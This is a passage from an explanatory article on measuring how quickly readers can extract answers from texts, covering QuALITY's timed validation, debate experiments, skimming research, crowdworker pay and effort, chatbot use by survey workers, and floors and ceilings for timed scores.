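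The difference in time can be very large. Suppose that "caves" appears six times in the first version, that typing it takes five seconds, and that checking each match takes four. If the right match is equally likely to be any of the six, the search takes 19 seconds on average. In the second version, the worker spends 25 seconds typing the word and checking the five remaining matches, doesn't find the answer, and has to start reading. At 260 words a minute, finding one sentence in a 4,000-word story takes nearly eight minutes on average, so the second version takes about 25 times as long as the first. With a printed copy and no search box, both versions would take the same time. A more experienced worker might search for "cav", which matches both words.

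The second version is harder for anyone who relies on keyword search, but that is because its words don't match the question's. Asking about "caverns" instead of "caves" would make the first version harder. QuALITY's question writers chose their wording after reading the text, and a bonus of $1.20 for each HARD question gave them a reason to avoid the text's words. A tenant with a question about the roof has no such motive, but may still use different words from the lease because they don't know that it includes the roof in "the structure".

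The answer options also give readers terms to search for, and Parrish and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for an odd result in their single-turn debate experiment. They had picked some wrong options because those options had tempted QuALITY's timed workers, and others because they had tempted untimed readers. Judges who had only the story got 70.2% of the questions right when the wrong option had tempted only timed workers, and 62.5% when it had tempted only untimed readers. One would expect the reverse, because the judges were also in a hurry.

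These judges had twice the time and two options instead of four, which gave them fewer words to search for. That may have made the task much easier, though Parrish and colleagues admit that it doesn't explain why the options that had fooled timed workers were the least effective. The result suggests that a wrong option that fools hurried readers under one set of rules can be much less effective under another.

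### Practice

Speed-validation scores rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and the most obvious explanation is that workers got better at searching. If workers guessed at random whenever they didn't find the answer, they found about 19% of the answers in the first round and 45% in the last.

A rise of this size changes which questions count as HARD. If each worker's chance of answering a question correctly equals the average for the round, the question has a 69% chance of coming out HARD in the first round and a 35% chance in the last. The same question could easily be HARD early and EASY late. These workers needed more than 45 seconds to reach 50% accuracy at the start of the project and less than 45 seconds by the end.

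Some of the rise may have come from changes in who was working. Pang and colleagues dropped 11 of their 45 workers for low accuracy, most of them after the first or second round. But even if those 11 had guessed every answer in the first round and had done an equal share of the work, removing them would have raised the average by only about 5 points. Others who scored badly may have quit, since they earned less. Pay also rose by a little over 10% after the first round, which seems too small to explain much.

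The questions also changed. Pang and colleagues hired two groups of writers, two months apart, and each group wrote three batches, so the first and last rounds probably tested different people's questions. After each batch, the writers learned which of their questions the timed workers had answered incorrectly. This feedback should have made later questions harder, in which case the scores understate how much the workers improved. A change in the kind of text is also unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores. Going from only Gutenberg stories to only Slate articles would lower the share of HARD questions by about 15 points, less than half of the fall from 69% to 35%.

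Judges in the single-turn debate experiment improved much less. Among those who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about 4 points from the first ten tasks to the last ten, with similar gains in all three conditions. With two options, a 4-point gain corresponds to finding about 8% more of the answers, compared with about 25% more in QuALITY. These judges also saw after every task whether they were right, which should have helped them learn.

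The amount of practice may explain part of the difference. QuALITY's workers gave roughly 850 timed answers each, if they shared the work equally, and probably few of the debate judges gave nearly as many. Parrish and colleagues think their judges may have got used to the format or found a moderately effective strategy. Practice is still the most likely cause of most of the rise in QuALITY, but it's hard to say how much of the rise it caused. To find out, an experimenter could put the same few questions into every round and give them to workers who had not seen them before.

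### Shortcuts in the debate experiment

Parrish and colleagues also asked the 102 judges who had done at least ten tasks in each condition how they had worked, and 91 replied. Judges who said they had read the snippets were more accurate in both conditions that included snippets, but those who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who had ignored them.

The survey doesn't prove that reading the snippets helped, because careful people may be more likely both to read snippets and to answer correctly. If care were the whole explanation, we might expect people who read the arguments to do better too. But careful people might also choose to ignore the arguments. In the survey, 21 judges said that they had skipped the arguments from the beginning or had given up on them after finding them misleading.

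Other habits had little to do with the story. Judges chose an option about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so favouring the longer one didn't help judges choose correctly. Each extra snippet raised an option's share of the choices by 2.8 points when judges saw only snippets, and by 4.2 points when they saw arguments as well. Judges may have been counting snippets because they couldn't check all the evidence.

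### What skimmers remember and when they move on

Psychologists have mostly studied skimming by people who have no question to answer. They give people too little time to read all of a text and then test what they remember. In experiments Michael Masson published in 1982, people read short texts at different speeds and then judged whether statements fitted what they had read. Faster reading harmed memory for important and unimportant points about equally, so the experiments gave little evidence that skimmers could pick out the important parts.

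Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, argued that those texts were too short for skimming to help. They gave 32 students two *Scientific American* articles of just over 3,000 words, each split into 11 pages, and a little over five minutes for each article. Reading a whole article in that time would have required a speed of 600 words a minute. Each student skimmed one article freely and read only the first or second half of the other, straight through. Skimming led to better memory for the important ideas, but not for minor details or for conclusions that readers had to infer.

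A second experiment suggests why. Its comparison group saw either the first half or the second half of every paragraph, and remembered about as much as the skimmers did. Duggan and Payne concluded that skimming may help mainly because it spreads a reader's attention over the whole text, rather than because skimmers recognise the most important passages. Their later paper, *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), reanalysed the same eye movements and found that readers did direct their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory for the text. Both accounts could be true if choosing passages well adds only a little to the benefit of sampling widely.

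Duggan and Payne think that skimmers read until a passage stops yielding enough new information, and then jump to the start of the next one. Eye tracking showed that skimmers spent more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of a page. They also spent longer on early pages, but this may partly reflect running out of time, since the students who read only half of an article did the same.

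If QuALITY's workers follow a similar rule when they have no good search term, they will take longer to find an answer at the end of a paragraph than the same answer at the beginning. An editor could then make the answer easier to extract by moving the sentence. But Duggan and Payne's students were trying to remember a whole article, whereas workers with a question can stop as soon as they find the answer.

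Layout also affected whether skimming helped. When Duggan and Payne arranged the pages like a website in which readers could move only up and down between levels, skimming was no better than reading half of the article. When they added links between pages on the same topic and links to the next topic, skimming again had an advantage for important ideas. They tested both layouts with the same articles and time limits, but with different students.

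Skill at skimming can't fully replace reading time. *So much to read, so little time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on speed reading and concludes that people are unlikely to double or triple their normal speed and still understand a text as well. It predicts that skimming will give moderate comprehension. In an experiment reported in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026), people under greater time pressure skipped more words, went back to reread less often, remembered less, and answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly.

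Bai and colleagues explain that readers go back to repair poor understanding, and weigh this benefit against the time it takes. Under time pressure, this tradeoff could lead to wrong answers on a question like the one about Sara and the Chevrolet ad, where her first reaction differs from her final opinion. A hurried worker might have both passages in view and still not stop to compare them.

### How knowing the question changes reading

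QuALITY's workers knew what they were looking for, unlike the students who skimmed. Yevgeni Berzak and colleagues have studied how this knowledge affects reading with OneStop, a collection of eye movements from 360 adults reading *Guardian* articles one paragraph at a time. Half of the readers saw a question before each paragraph, without its answer options, and the other half saw it only afterwards. Nobody could go back to the paragraph to answer.

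Readers who knew the question read faster on average, but speed was only part of the difference. In *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024) used eye-movement recordings to predict which readers had seen the question first. Using only the average reading time per word, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining 12 models, most of which used detailed eye movements and some of which also used the text, raised this to 91%. A reader with a question therefore moves through a paragraph differently, and results from people skimming for the general idea may not apply to people looking for one fact.

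Readers sometimes misunderstood a passage even when they knew the question in advance. Each OneStop question has one wrong answer that reflects a misunderstanding of the relevant passage. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024) reports that readers chose that answer 7.7% of the time when they had seen the question first and 10.3% of the time when they had not. The texts were single paragraphs, so readers had very little to search. In a 45-second test on a whole story, some wrong answers must also come from people who found the right passage and misunderstood it.

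General reading skill still matters when people know the question. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) reports that when people read in English as a second language to answer a question, a measure based on their reading speed correlated at 0.44 to 0.59 with their scores on two standard English tests. Two groups with the same search box and the same question could therefore differ in how hard they find the same text.

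Annotators marked the part of the paragraph that is essential for answering each of OneStop's 486 questions, as *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) describes. QuALITY has no such marking. *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compared how long 269 readers looked inside and outside the marked part. If a QuALITY story were marked the same way, an experimenter with an eye tracker could tell whether a worker who answered wrongly never looked at the essential passage or looked at it and still got the question wrong.

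### What to hold constant

A timed score measures a text together with a way of reading it, so scores for two texts are comparable only if people can read both in the same way. Search tools are probably the most important thing to control. In an invented example, two leases give the same answer about a leaking roof, but lease A uses the word "roof" and lease B says "structure". Four groups of 100 tenants each have one minute:

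| Correct answers out of 100 | With a search box | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lease A | 72 | 41 |
| Lease B | 44 | 40 |

Lease A is much easier to use than lease B with a search box, but no easier on paper. Both results are correct, and the better test is the one that matches how tenants will read the lease. But if an experimenter tested lease A on a screen and lease B on paper, they would learn very little about the leases from the scores. Layout can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. A browser's search normally covers only the page on display, so ctrl+F works much better on a report that fills one long page than on the same report split into 11 pages.

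Both groups should also see the question at the same point, with the same number of answer options. The wording is harder to equalise, because a question that uses one lease's vocabulary favours that lease. An experimenter could collect questions from tenants who haven't seen either lease, or ask each question in several wordings and average the scores.

Readers improve with practice, so a text that comes later will tend to look easier. Experimenters could deal with this by letting everyone train on unrelated texts until their scores stop rising, and then mixing the texts they want to compare in every session. In QuALITY, practice could explain part of the difference between Gutenberg stories and Slate articles if a larger share of the Slate articles came up in the later rounds.

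It would be easy to log what people typed and which matches they visited, and researchers could use the log to see why people failed. A worker who searched for "caves", checked five matches and ran out of time needed a better search term or more time. One who reached the sentence about the 37 caverns and still chose "forty seven" had already done the work of finding it and went wrong afterwards.

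## Pay, effort and differences between readers

A worker who picks the wrong option after 45 seconds may have searched hard and failed, or may have clicked at random to reach the next paid question. Both count as wrong answers, but only the first is evidence that the information was hard to extract. If many workers didn't try, timed scores make every text seem harder to extract information from than it is.

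### What trying was worth

In speed validation, Pang and colleagues paid $2.25 for a task of ten questions, plus 20 cents for each correct answer. Guessing among the four options would earn an average bonus of 5 cents per question. Workers answered 48.2% of questions correctly, for an average bonus of 9.6 cents, so trying earned them 4.6 cents more per question than guessing would have. In the single-turn debate experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer. They kept the base pay low and the bonus high to discourage guessing, but each question had only two options, so a guesser would still have earned the bonus half the time.

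| | QuALITY speed validation | Single-turn debate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay per question | 22.5 cents | 15 cents |
| Average bonus from guessing | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| Average bonus from trying | 9.6 cents | 26 cents |
| Hourly earnings from trying | about $17 | $16.40 |
| Hourly earnings from guessing | $33 | $42 |

The hourly earnings from trying are the researchers' own estimates, which for the debate assume 65% accuracy and 90 seconds per question. Neither team gives a figure for guessing, but the figures in the table follow from the pay rules if a guesser spends 30 seconds on each question. On these assumptions, the extra time honest workers spent on a question earned them only about $4 an hour. The deterrent to guessing was the threat of disqualification, since both teams mixed in catch questions and barred people who did badly on them.

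The bonus is also a weak reason to keep going after a search has failed. For a debate judge who has 20 seconds left and no idea which option is right, finding the answer would raise the expected bonus from 20 cents to 40. But at $16.40 an hour, 20 seconds spent on the next question are worth about 9 cents, so continuing earns more only if the judge has at least a 46% chance of finding the answer in that time. The median judge who had only the story stopped with 21 seconds left. Judges who were thinking about money would have behaved much like this, though it doesn't prove that they were.

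Pang and colleagues told their workers that there was no penalty for wrong answers and that "a few of the questions" could be answered in 45 seconds. A worker who concludes from this that most questions can't be answered in that time has little reason to try a second search term.

Untimed readers had a stronger incentive to answer correctly. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer and had to stay above 75% accuracy to keep the work. If a reader disagreed with the question writers on at least 40% of an article's questions, the researchers threw out that reader's answers and had the questions answered again. They had no such rule for timed answers, because they were hoping for low timed scores. Some of the gap of more than 40 points between timed and untimed accuracy may therefore come from differences in pay and quality control.

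Higher pay might not have made the timed workers try harder. In experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, people who were paid more per task, regardless of quality, did more tasks but did not do them any better, apparently because they also came to think their work was worth more. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues tested bonuses for good work on the same site in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* and found that they improve quality on some tasks.

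It is unclear whether timed reading is one of those tasks. An experimenter could find out by randomly offering 20 cents for some questions and $2 for others, under the same time limit. If scores were much higher at $2, the 20-cent scores would partly reflect a lack of effort.

### How well the safeguards worked

Both teams began by testing applicants. For QuALITY, 148 people answered questions about a text of about 3,000 words, and 45 passed. They had to answer nearly all of the clear questions correctly and recognise at least one of the two deliberately ambiguous ones. For the debate, 400 people took an easier test with ten questions on five short passages, and 249 passed. A careless person would probably fail either test, but someone could work carefully to earn the qualification bonus and then stop trying.

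During the work, about one question in ten was a catch question. Debate judges who had seen at least five of these in one condition had a median accuracy of 88.9% on them, compared with an average of 83.8% in QuALITY.

These results put a rough limit on how much blind guessing there was. Suppose that QuALITY's workers always got a catch question right when they tried. Blind guesses among four options are wrong three-quarters of the time, so an error rate of 16.2% would mean that they guessed on 21.6% of the catch questions. If they guessed equally often on ordinary questions, their accuracy when they did try was

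(0.482 − 0.216 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.216) = 0.546

Some mistakes on catch questions were presumably honest, so the true figure should lie between 48.2% and 54.6%. This kind of guessing therefore explains at most about 6 points of the gap between timed and untimed readers. If the median judge is typical, the same calculation raises the accuracy of debate judges who had only the story from 68% to about 73%.

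The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that people guess as often on catch questions as on ordinary ones. A worker could spend ten seconds finding out who spoke a particular line, but give up on every question that needs more than one search. That worker would do very well on catch questions and fail most of the HARD ones. Correct answers to catch questions are therefore good evidence that people made an effort when the search was easy, but very little evidence that they persisted when it was hard.

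The catch questions in the debate also tested different things in different conditions. Judges who had only the story got some of QuALITY's catch questions. For judges with snippets or arguments, Parrish and colleagues attached material from an unrelated question to the wrong option, and a judge could notice that mismatch without looking at the story.

Only 6.2% of the debate judges lost access to the task because of catch questions, which Parrish and colleagues take as a sign that most people tried. But the rule barred judges with accuracy below 60% only once they had done five catch questions in one condition, which takes about 50 tasks. Of the 194 judges, 92 did fewer than ten tasks in at least one condition, so many of them may never have faced the check. Each question had two options, so a judge who guessed blindly had an even chance of getting at least three of the first five right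 and keeping access. That chance fell to about 19% by the tenth catch question, so the rule was much better at removing guessers who did many tasks, and judges who did many tasks had the most influence on the results.

QuALITY's rule was harder to pass by guessing. Workers needed at least 50% on catch questions in each round, and blind guessing would average 25%. With about 16 catch questions per worker in a round, a guesser would have had roughly a 3% chance of passing. Two workers fell below the threshold, and both had also done badly on the untimed task.

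### Answers that come too quickly

Educational researchers can spot people who aren't trying more directly, by looking at how fast they answer. An answer given sooner than the person could have read the question counts as a rapid guess. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, argues that rapid guesses indicate disengagement whether or not the test matters to the person taking it.

In *An Investigation of Examinee Test-Taking Effort on a Large-Scale Assessment*, Setzer, Wise and colleagues (2013) found rapid guesses in about 1% of responses, and report that even small amounts can shift rankings. How often people guessed rapidly was related to the length of the question, its position in the test, and whether it came with extra reading material.

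That last result makes it harder to compare texts. If people give up sooner when they see a long document, a 40-page lease will score lower than a four-page one partly because fewer people tried. Real tenants also give up on long leases, which is an argument for including this effect in the measure, but a tenant with a leaking ceiling has a much better reason to keep reading than a worker with 20 cents at stake.

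Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, corrected for rapid guessing by adding response times to a standard model that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When rapid guessing was present, the modified model fitted the data better than the standard one and estimated the properties of the questions more accurately.

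In a timed reading test, the correction would have to distinguish early guesses from late ones. The test is meant to make workers guess when they can't find the answer in time, so a wrong guess after 44 seconds of searching is evidence that the answer is hard to find. A worker who guesses three seconds after opening the article probably never looked. Each question in QuALITY had its own 45 seconds, so running out of time on earlier questions can't explain such an early guess. Cases in between are harder to classify. Someone who tries one search term and quits after 15 seconds has made some effort, and a time threshold can't determine whether another 30 seconds would have been enough.

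### Paying people not to answer

In the two-turn debate experiment, the rewards for abstaining changed the judges' scores considerably. Under the first rules, abstaining earned 15 cents, while the most confident answer earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong. Judges were therefore better off abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure.

Judges turned out to be more confident than the researchers had expected. In a survey after the pilot, several said that they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. Parrish and colleagues then raised the reward for abstaining to 20 cents and cut the top reward for a right answer to 45 cents, so that it paid to abstain below 75% confidence. They also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task. For judges with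 the story and snippets but no arguments, the first-round results were:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rules | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Stronger reward for abstaining | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |

Under the new rules, the share of correct answers fell by 11.5 points, although the time limit and the kind of text stayed the same. When Parrish and colleagues excluded abstentions, the new rules had no significant effect on accuracy. If abstentions count as failures, these judges could reach 70% accuracy within five minutes under the old rules but needed longer under the new ones. This difference does not show that the answers had become harder to extract.

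Most of the answers that judges withheld would probably have been right. Abstentions rose by 15 points, and a fall in correct answers accounted for more than three-quarters of that rise. Forcing a choice, as QuALITY does by telling people to make an educated guess, captures this partial knowledge but also counts lucky guesses. An experimenter could get the benefits of both forced choice and abstention by requiring an answer and then asking people how sure they are.

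### Better and worse readers

People who were good at the debate task in one condition tended to be good at it in the others. Among judges who had done at least ten tasks in each condition, Parrish and colleagues found these correlations between scores:

| Conditions compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Story alone, and story with snippets | 0.30 |
| Story alone, and story with snippets and arguments | 0.43 |
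| Story with snippets, with and without arguments | 0.15 |

These correlations are modest, but each judge's score is based on few answers, so chance variation hides some of the real differences. Suppose each judge did 20 tasks in each condition and average accuracy was about 70%. A correlation of 0.3 would then mean judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points. About a sixth of the judges would have a true accuracy above 77%, and another sixth below 63%. These differences are larger than the 5 points that snippets added.

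Parrish and colleagues suggest that some judges were better at working out which words to search for. But the correlations would look the same if some judges tried harder than others in every condition. Judges' average time didn't correlate with their accuracy, which counts somewhat against this second explanation, since we would expect people who weren't trying to be both fast and wrong. This isn't decisive, because very good searchers are also fast and could hide the correlation.

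Choosing good readers lowers the measured time needed to extract information from a text. In an invented example, half of all tenants have a 75% chance of finding the roof clause in their lease within two minutes, and the other half have a 45% chance. Overall accuracy is 60%, so tenants in general need more than two minutes to reach 70%. If the experimenter first gives everyone a reading test and keeps only the better half, that group needs two minutes or less to reach 70%. Both figures are correct for the readers they describe, but a landlord who wants a lease that ordinary tenants can use should look at the figure for tenants in general.

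QuALITY's workers were the 30% of applicants who passed a demanding test, and to apply they needed more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 98%. The general public would probably need longer to find the same answers. The pilot judges in the single-turn debate were selected even more strictly. Besides passing a reading test, they had to beat chance on the timed task itself in at least two of the three conditions, which removed the people for whom the answers were hardest to extract. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fast reader from their experiment, the person for whom extracting the answers was easiest.

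Screening out weaker readers does less harm when comparing two texts, if the same people read both. But good readers may benefit more than poor ones from an index or a search box, so even the difference between two texts can depend on who passed the screening test. Experimenters could let weaker readers take part, record everyone's untimed reading score, and report the timed results separately by skill level.

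### When the worker has a chatbot

The QuALITY and single-turn debate workers did their timed tasks before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone repeating the experiments online today would have to account for workers who can give the question to a chatbot. A good chatbot would make answers seem easier to extract than they are, which is the opposite of the error caused by a lack of effort.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two recruitment sites in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI for their written answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, which both Pang's and Parrish's teams used. All participants had an approval rating above 98%, so filtering by approval rating no longer does much to prevent this. Each group had only about 50 people,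 but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, gives a much lower figure for Mechanical Turk because it counted something else, programs that complete surveys by themselves. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, these programs made up 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer elsewhere. Most looked more like old-fashioned bots than modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could get past survey checks, objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

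Neither study measured how many people use AI to answer multiple-choice reading questions. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension check correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got the question right, so the suspected users probably hadn't asked them. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users wrote their open-ended answers with AI and clicked carelessly through the rest.

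But people in that survey got a flat fee. A bonus for each correct answer gives people a reason to use AI on multiple-choice questions too. In a laboratory experiment, *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption* (2026) found that people used a language model more when their pay depended on performance than when they got a lump sum. A bonus like the one Pang and colleagues offered to make people search could now lead them to use a chatbot.

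Paid workers have a financial incentive to use AI models to answer questions. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. At a typical payment of 25 cents per correct answer, every model would have earned more than it cost to run. The two best were right 82.5% of the time, and 20 attempts at a task cost less than 25 cents on average. Belotti and colleagues conclude that performance on unsupervised tasks may no longer reflect human effort. On QuALITY, a worker who matched the 86.4% that GPT-4o scored from short extracts would earn about 17 cents per question in bonuses instead of 9.6 cents.

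A time limit might do little to prevent this. In QuALITY's test, the clock starts only when the worker opens the article, so a worker today could first ask a chatbot about a story that has been online for decades. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant available. A 30-second limit made them less accurate, but they still relied heavily on the assistant.

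Some researchers try to stop participants from using AI. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) disabled copying and pasting, told participants not to use outside tools, and excluded anyone who had viewed more than half of the rating screens for under 15 seconds. A minimum viewing time makes sense for ratings, but in a timed reading test it would also exclude people who find the answer quickly. Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

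Other studies let people use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a human baseline from 424 fact-checkers on Prolific, who could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Allowing AI in a timed reading test would be reasonable if the readers of interest also have a chatbot, like the investors who ask an AI model about company filings. But the experimenter would need to give everyone the same model. Otherwise, a difference in results between two leases could come from readers using different models.

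*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with about 3,000 participants, is designed to test how AI use changes with basic pay, bonuses, tools that discourage it, and sanctions for it.

Until then, the safest way to measure unaided reading is probably to test people in a supervised room. Online, an experimenter could record when workers leave the page. Xu and Malkin found this unreliable in an ordinary survey, where people switch tabs for many reasons. It should be more reliable in a 45-second test, because a worker looking for the answer in the article has no time to look at anything else. But it wouldn't detect anyone who photographs the screen with a phone.

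## Ceilings, floors and the choice of questions

To interpret a timed score, we need to know its ceiling, the accuracy readers reach with unlimited time (λ in the speed-accuracy function), and its floor, the accuracy they reach without the text. For example, if 60% of tenants can tell from a timed reading of a lease who pays for the roof, that score would be good if only 65% could answer with unlimited time, but bad if 58% could answer without reading the lease.

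### Why unlimited time doesn't give 100%

When Pang and colleagues gave QuALITY questions to three new readers with no time limit, the majority answer was correct on 97.0% of EASY questions and 89.1% of HARD ones. These percentages fit 6 mistakes on about 202 EASY questions and 18 on about 165 HARD ones, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, though the HARD figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

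One likely cause is ambiguity, since more reading won't help if two options fit the story equally well. In the main untimed check, readers rated HARD questions clear slightly less often than EASY ones (92.8% against 95.1%). But ambiguity that readers notice can explain only part of the difference in ceilings. Readers called HARD questions unclear about one and a half times as often as EASY ones, while the majority answer was wrong more than three and a half times as often. The new readers also rated 98.5% of the questions as clear, but their majority disagreed with the answer key on 6.5%, so most of the questions they got wrong must have seemed clear to them.

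The readers tended to get the same questions wrong. In the main check, individuals agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three such readers would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 93.5%. This suggests that many mistakes come from the question, such as a misleading option or a wrong key, rather than from momentary carelessness. Even the question writers disagreed with the final answer on about 4% of the questions. For ten articles, readers kept disagreeing with the question writers after several rounds of new answers, perhaps because one of the writers had misunderstood the text.

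Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could reach an accuracy of about 92.5%, even though the experiment used only HARD questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. After each debate, they asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it arguable 10% of the time and wrong 3% of the time, and the estimate counts an arguable answer as half right. Michael and colleagues think the true ceiling may be higher, because people can sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind even if they disagree with it. That skill helps judges in this experiment but is unrelated to extracting information from a story.

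The ceiling also depends on who is reading. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) compared the school exam questions in RACE with OneStopQA, the questions later used in the OneStop eye-tracking studies. Three people checked each question, and all three found no single right answer for 18.3% of the RACE questions and 3.4% of the OneStopQA ones. From these checks, they estimated ceilings of 88.8% for RACE and 97.9% for OneStopQA.

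Twelve students in a laboratory came close to both ceilings, scoring 84.7% and 95.3%. Online workers scored only about 75% and 81%, although they had the passage in front of them and earned a bonus for each correct answer. A comparison of timed online workers with untimed students would therefore include a difference in care or ability as well as the effect of the time limit. The same kind of people should do the timed and untimed tasks, for similar pay.

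If everyone can finish a text in time, we learn almost nothing about how hard it is to extract information from it. Suppose tenants have five minutes with each of two notices, and 97% answer correctly on each. The typical tenant might need 15 seconds for one notice and four minutes for the other, but the results show only that five minutes is enough for 97% to answer correctly on either.

### Correcting for guesses

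The simplest floor is blind guessing. If a share k of readers find the answer and the rest choose at random among m options, accuracy is A = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (A − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Accuracy in speed validation was 48.2% with four options, so k is (0.482 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 31%. In the single-turn debate experiment, judges with only the story scored 68.0% with two options, so k is 36%. The raw scores are 20 points apart, but most of that difference comes from the number of options.

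The correction works only if readers who haven't found the answer choose evenly among the options. In this invented example, 20% of tenants find the roof clause in time, and the question has four options:

| What the other 80% do | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly among all four options | 40% | 20% |
| Rule out two silly options and guess between the others | 60% | 47% |
| Mostly choose a tempting distractor, and are right 10% of the time | 28% | 4% |

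The same number of tenants found the clause each time, but the corrected score ranges from 4% to 47%. It can also be negative. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators shown the most misleading arguments chose correctly between two options 41.5% of the time, so the correction would put the share who found the answer at −17%.

### Withholding the text

A better floor is the accuracy people reach when they see the question and the options but not the text. This accounts for options that common sense can rule out and for distractors that look right before reading the text.

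In 2021, Pang and colleagues tested language models on the questions without the article. The best model, trained on RACE and then on QuALITY, scored 43.3% on all questions and 38.2% on HARD ones, which implies about 48% on EASY ones. Some questions may therefore be EASY partly because the options give the answer away, rather than because the answer is quick to find. If people could guess as well as this model, 45 seconds with the article would have added only 5 points to their score.

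People probably can't guess answers as well as trained models can. When Berzak and colleagues withheld the passage, people got about 32% of OneStopQA questions right and a trained model got 37%. On RACE, people got 39% and the model got 47%. Berzak and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up statistical patterns in its training questions that people would find hard to spot.

People and the model were both right on 12% of the OneStopQA questions and 18% of the RACE ones. This is almost exactly the overlap we would expect if they guessed correctly independently of each other, since 32% of 37% is 12% for OneStopQA. A model's score may therefore give a rough idea of how guessable a whole dataset is, but it doesn't help identify which questions people can guess.

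Khan and colleagues measured a human floor for HARD questions with two options. People who saw neither the story nor a debate were right 60% of the time, 10 points above chance. The researchers chose only questions about science fiction so that real-world knowledge wouldn't help. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues faced similar questions, and before 91% of the debates they gave each option a probability between 45% and 55%. People may be better at guessing than they realise. But the two experiments used different people, and Khan and colleagues tested only 24 questions, so another batch could easily have given 55% or 65%.

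The floor also rises with what a reader already knows. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) gave models QuALITY questions with the article's title and author, but not the article. GPT-3.5 scored 44.8% and GPT-4 scored 51.3%, which is higher than people scored after 45 seconds with the text. Some of GPT-4's score may come from memory, since it had probably seen many of the stories during training.

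Yang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on a large collection of text that GPT-4 had written about the articles. Its score on the same questions, answered without the articles, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. A lawyer who has read hundreds of leases has a similar advantage, so a correct answer in ten seconds doesn't show whether a particular lease was easy to use.

### A score between the bounds

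With both bounds measured, an experimenter can work out how far the timed readers got from one to the other:

N = (timed − withheld) / (untimed − withheld)

Khan and colleagues use the same formula, under the name "performance gap recovered", to compare ways of helping judges. If each reader has learned either nothing from the text or everything they ever will when the time runs out, N is the share of readers who have finished learning.

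In an invented example, tenants get one minute with each of two leases:

| | Lease A | Lease B |
|---|---|---|
| Text withheld | 45% | 25% |
| One minute | 60% | 55% |
| Unlimited time | 95% | 65% |
| Normalised score (N) | 30% | 75% |

Lease A has the higher raw score, mostly because its question is easier to guess. Tenants who read lease B for a minute get three-quarters of what they will ever get from it. But a third of its readers never find the right answer, so this doesn't make lease B better. A landlord would want to know the ceiling as well as the normalised score.

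The normalised score fails if partial reading is worse than none. Suppose tenants would score 40% without a lease and 90% with unlimited time. Half of them finish within a minute and score 90%. The other half see a clause that makes the landlord pay, miss the exception two pages later, and score only 20%. Overall accuracy is 55%, so N is 30%, even though half of the tenants finished. QuALITY's question about Sara and the Chevrolet ad could mislead partial readers in the same way, because her first reaction is the wrong answer.

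The normalised score also has a larger margin of error, because it combines three measurements. With 100 tenants in each group, the raw one-minute scores have margins of about 10 points, while the normalised scores have margins of about 24 points for lease A and 30 for lease B. If the bounds are close together, a small error in any of the three scores can change N greatly.

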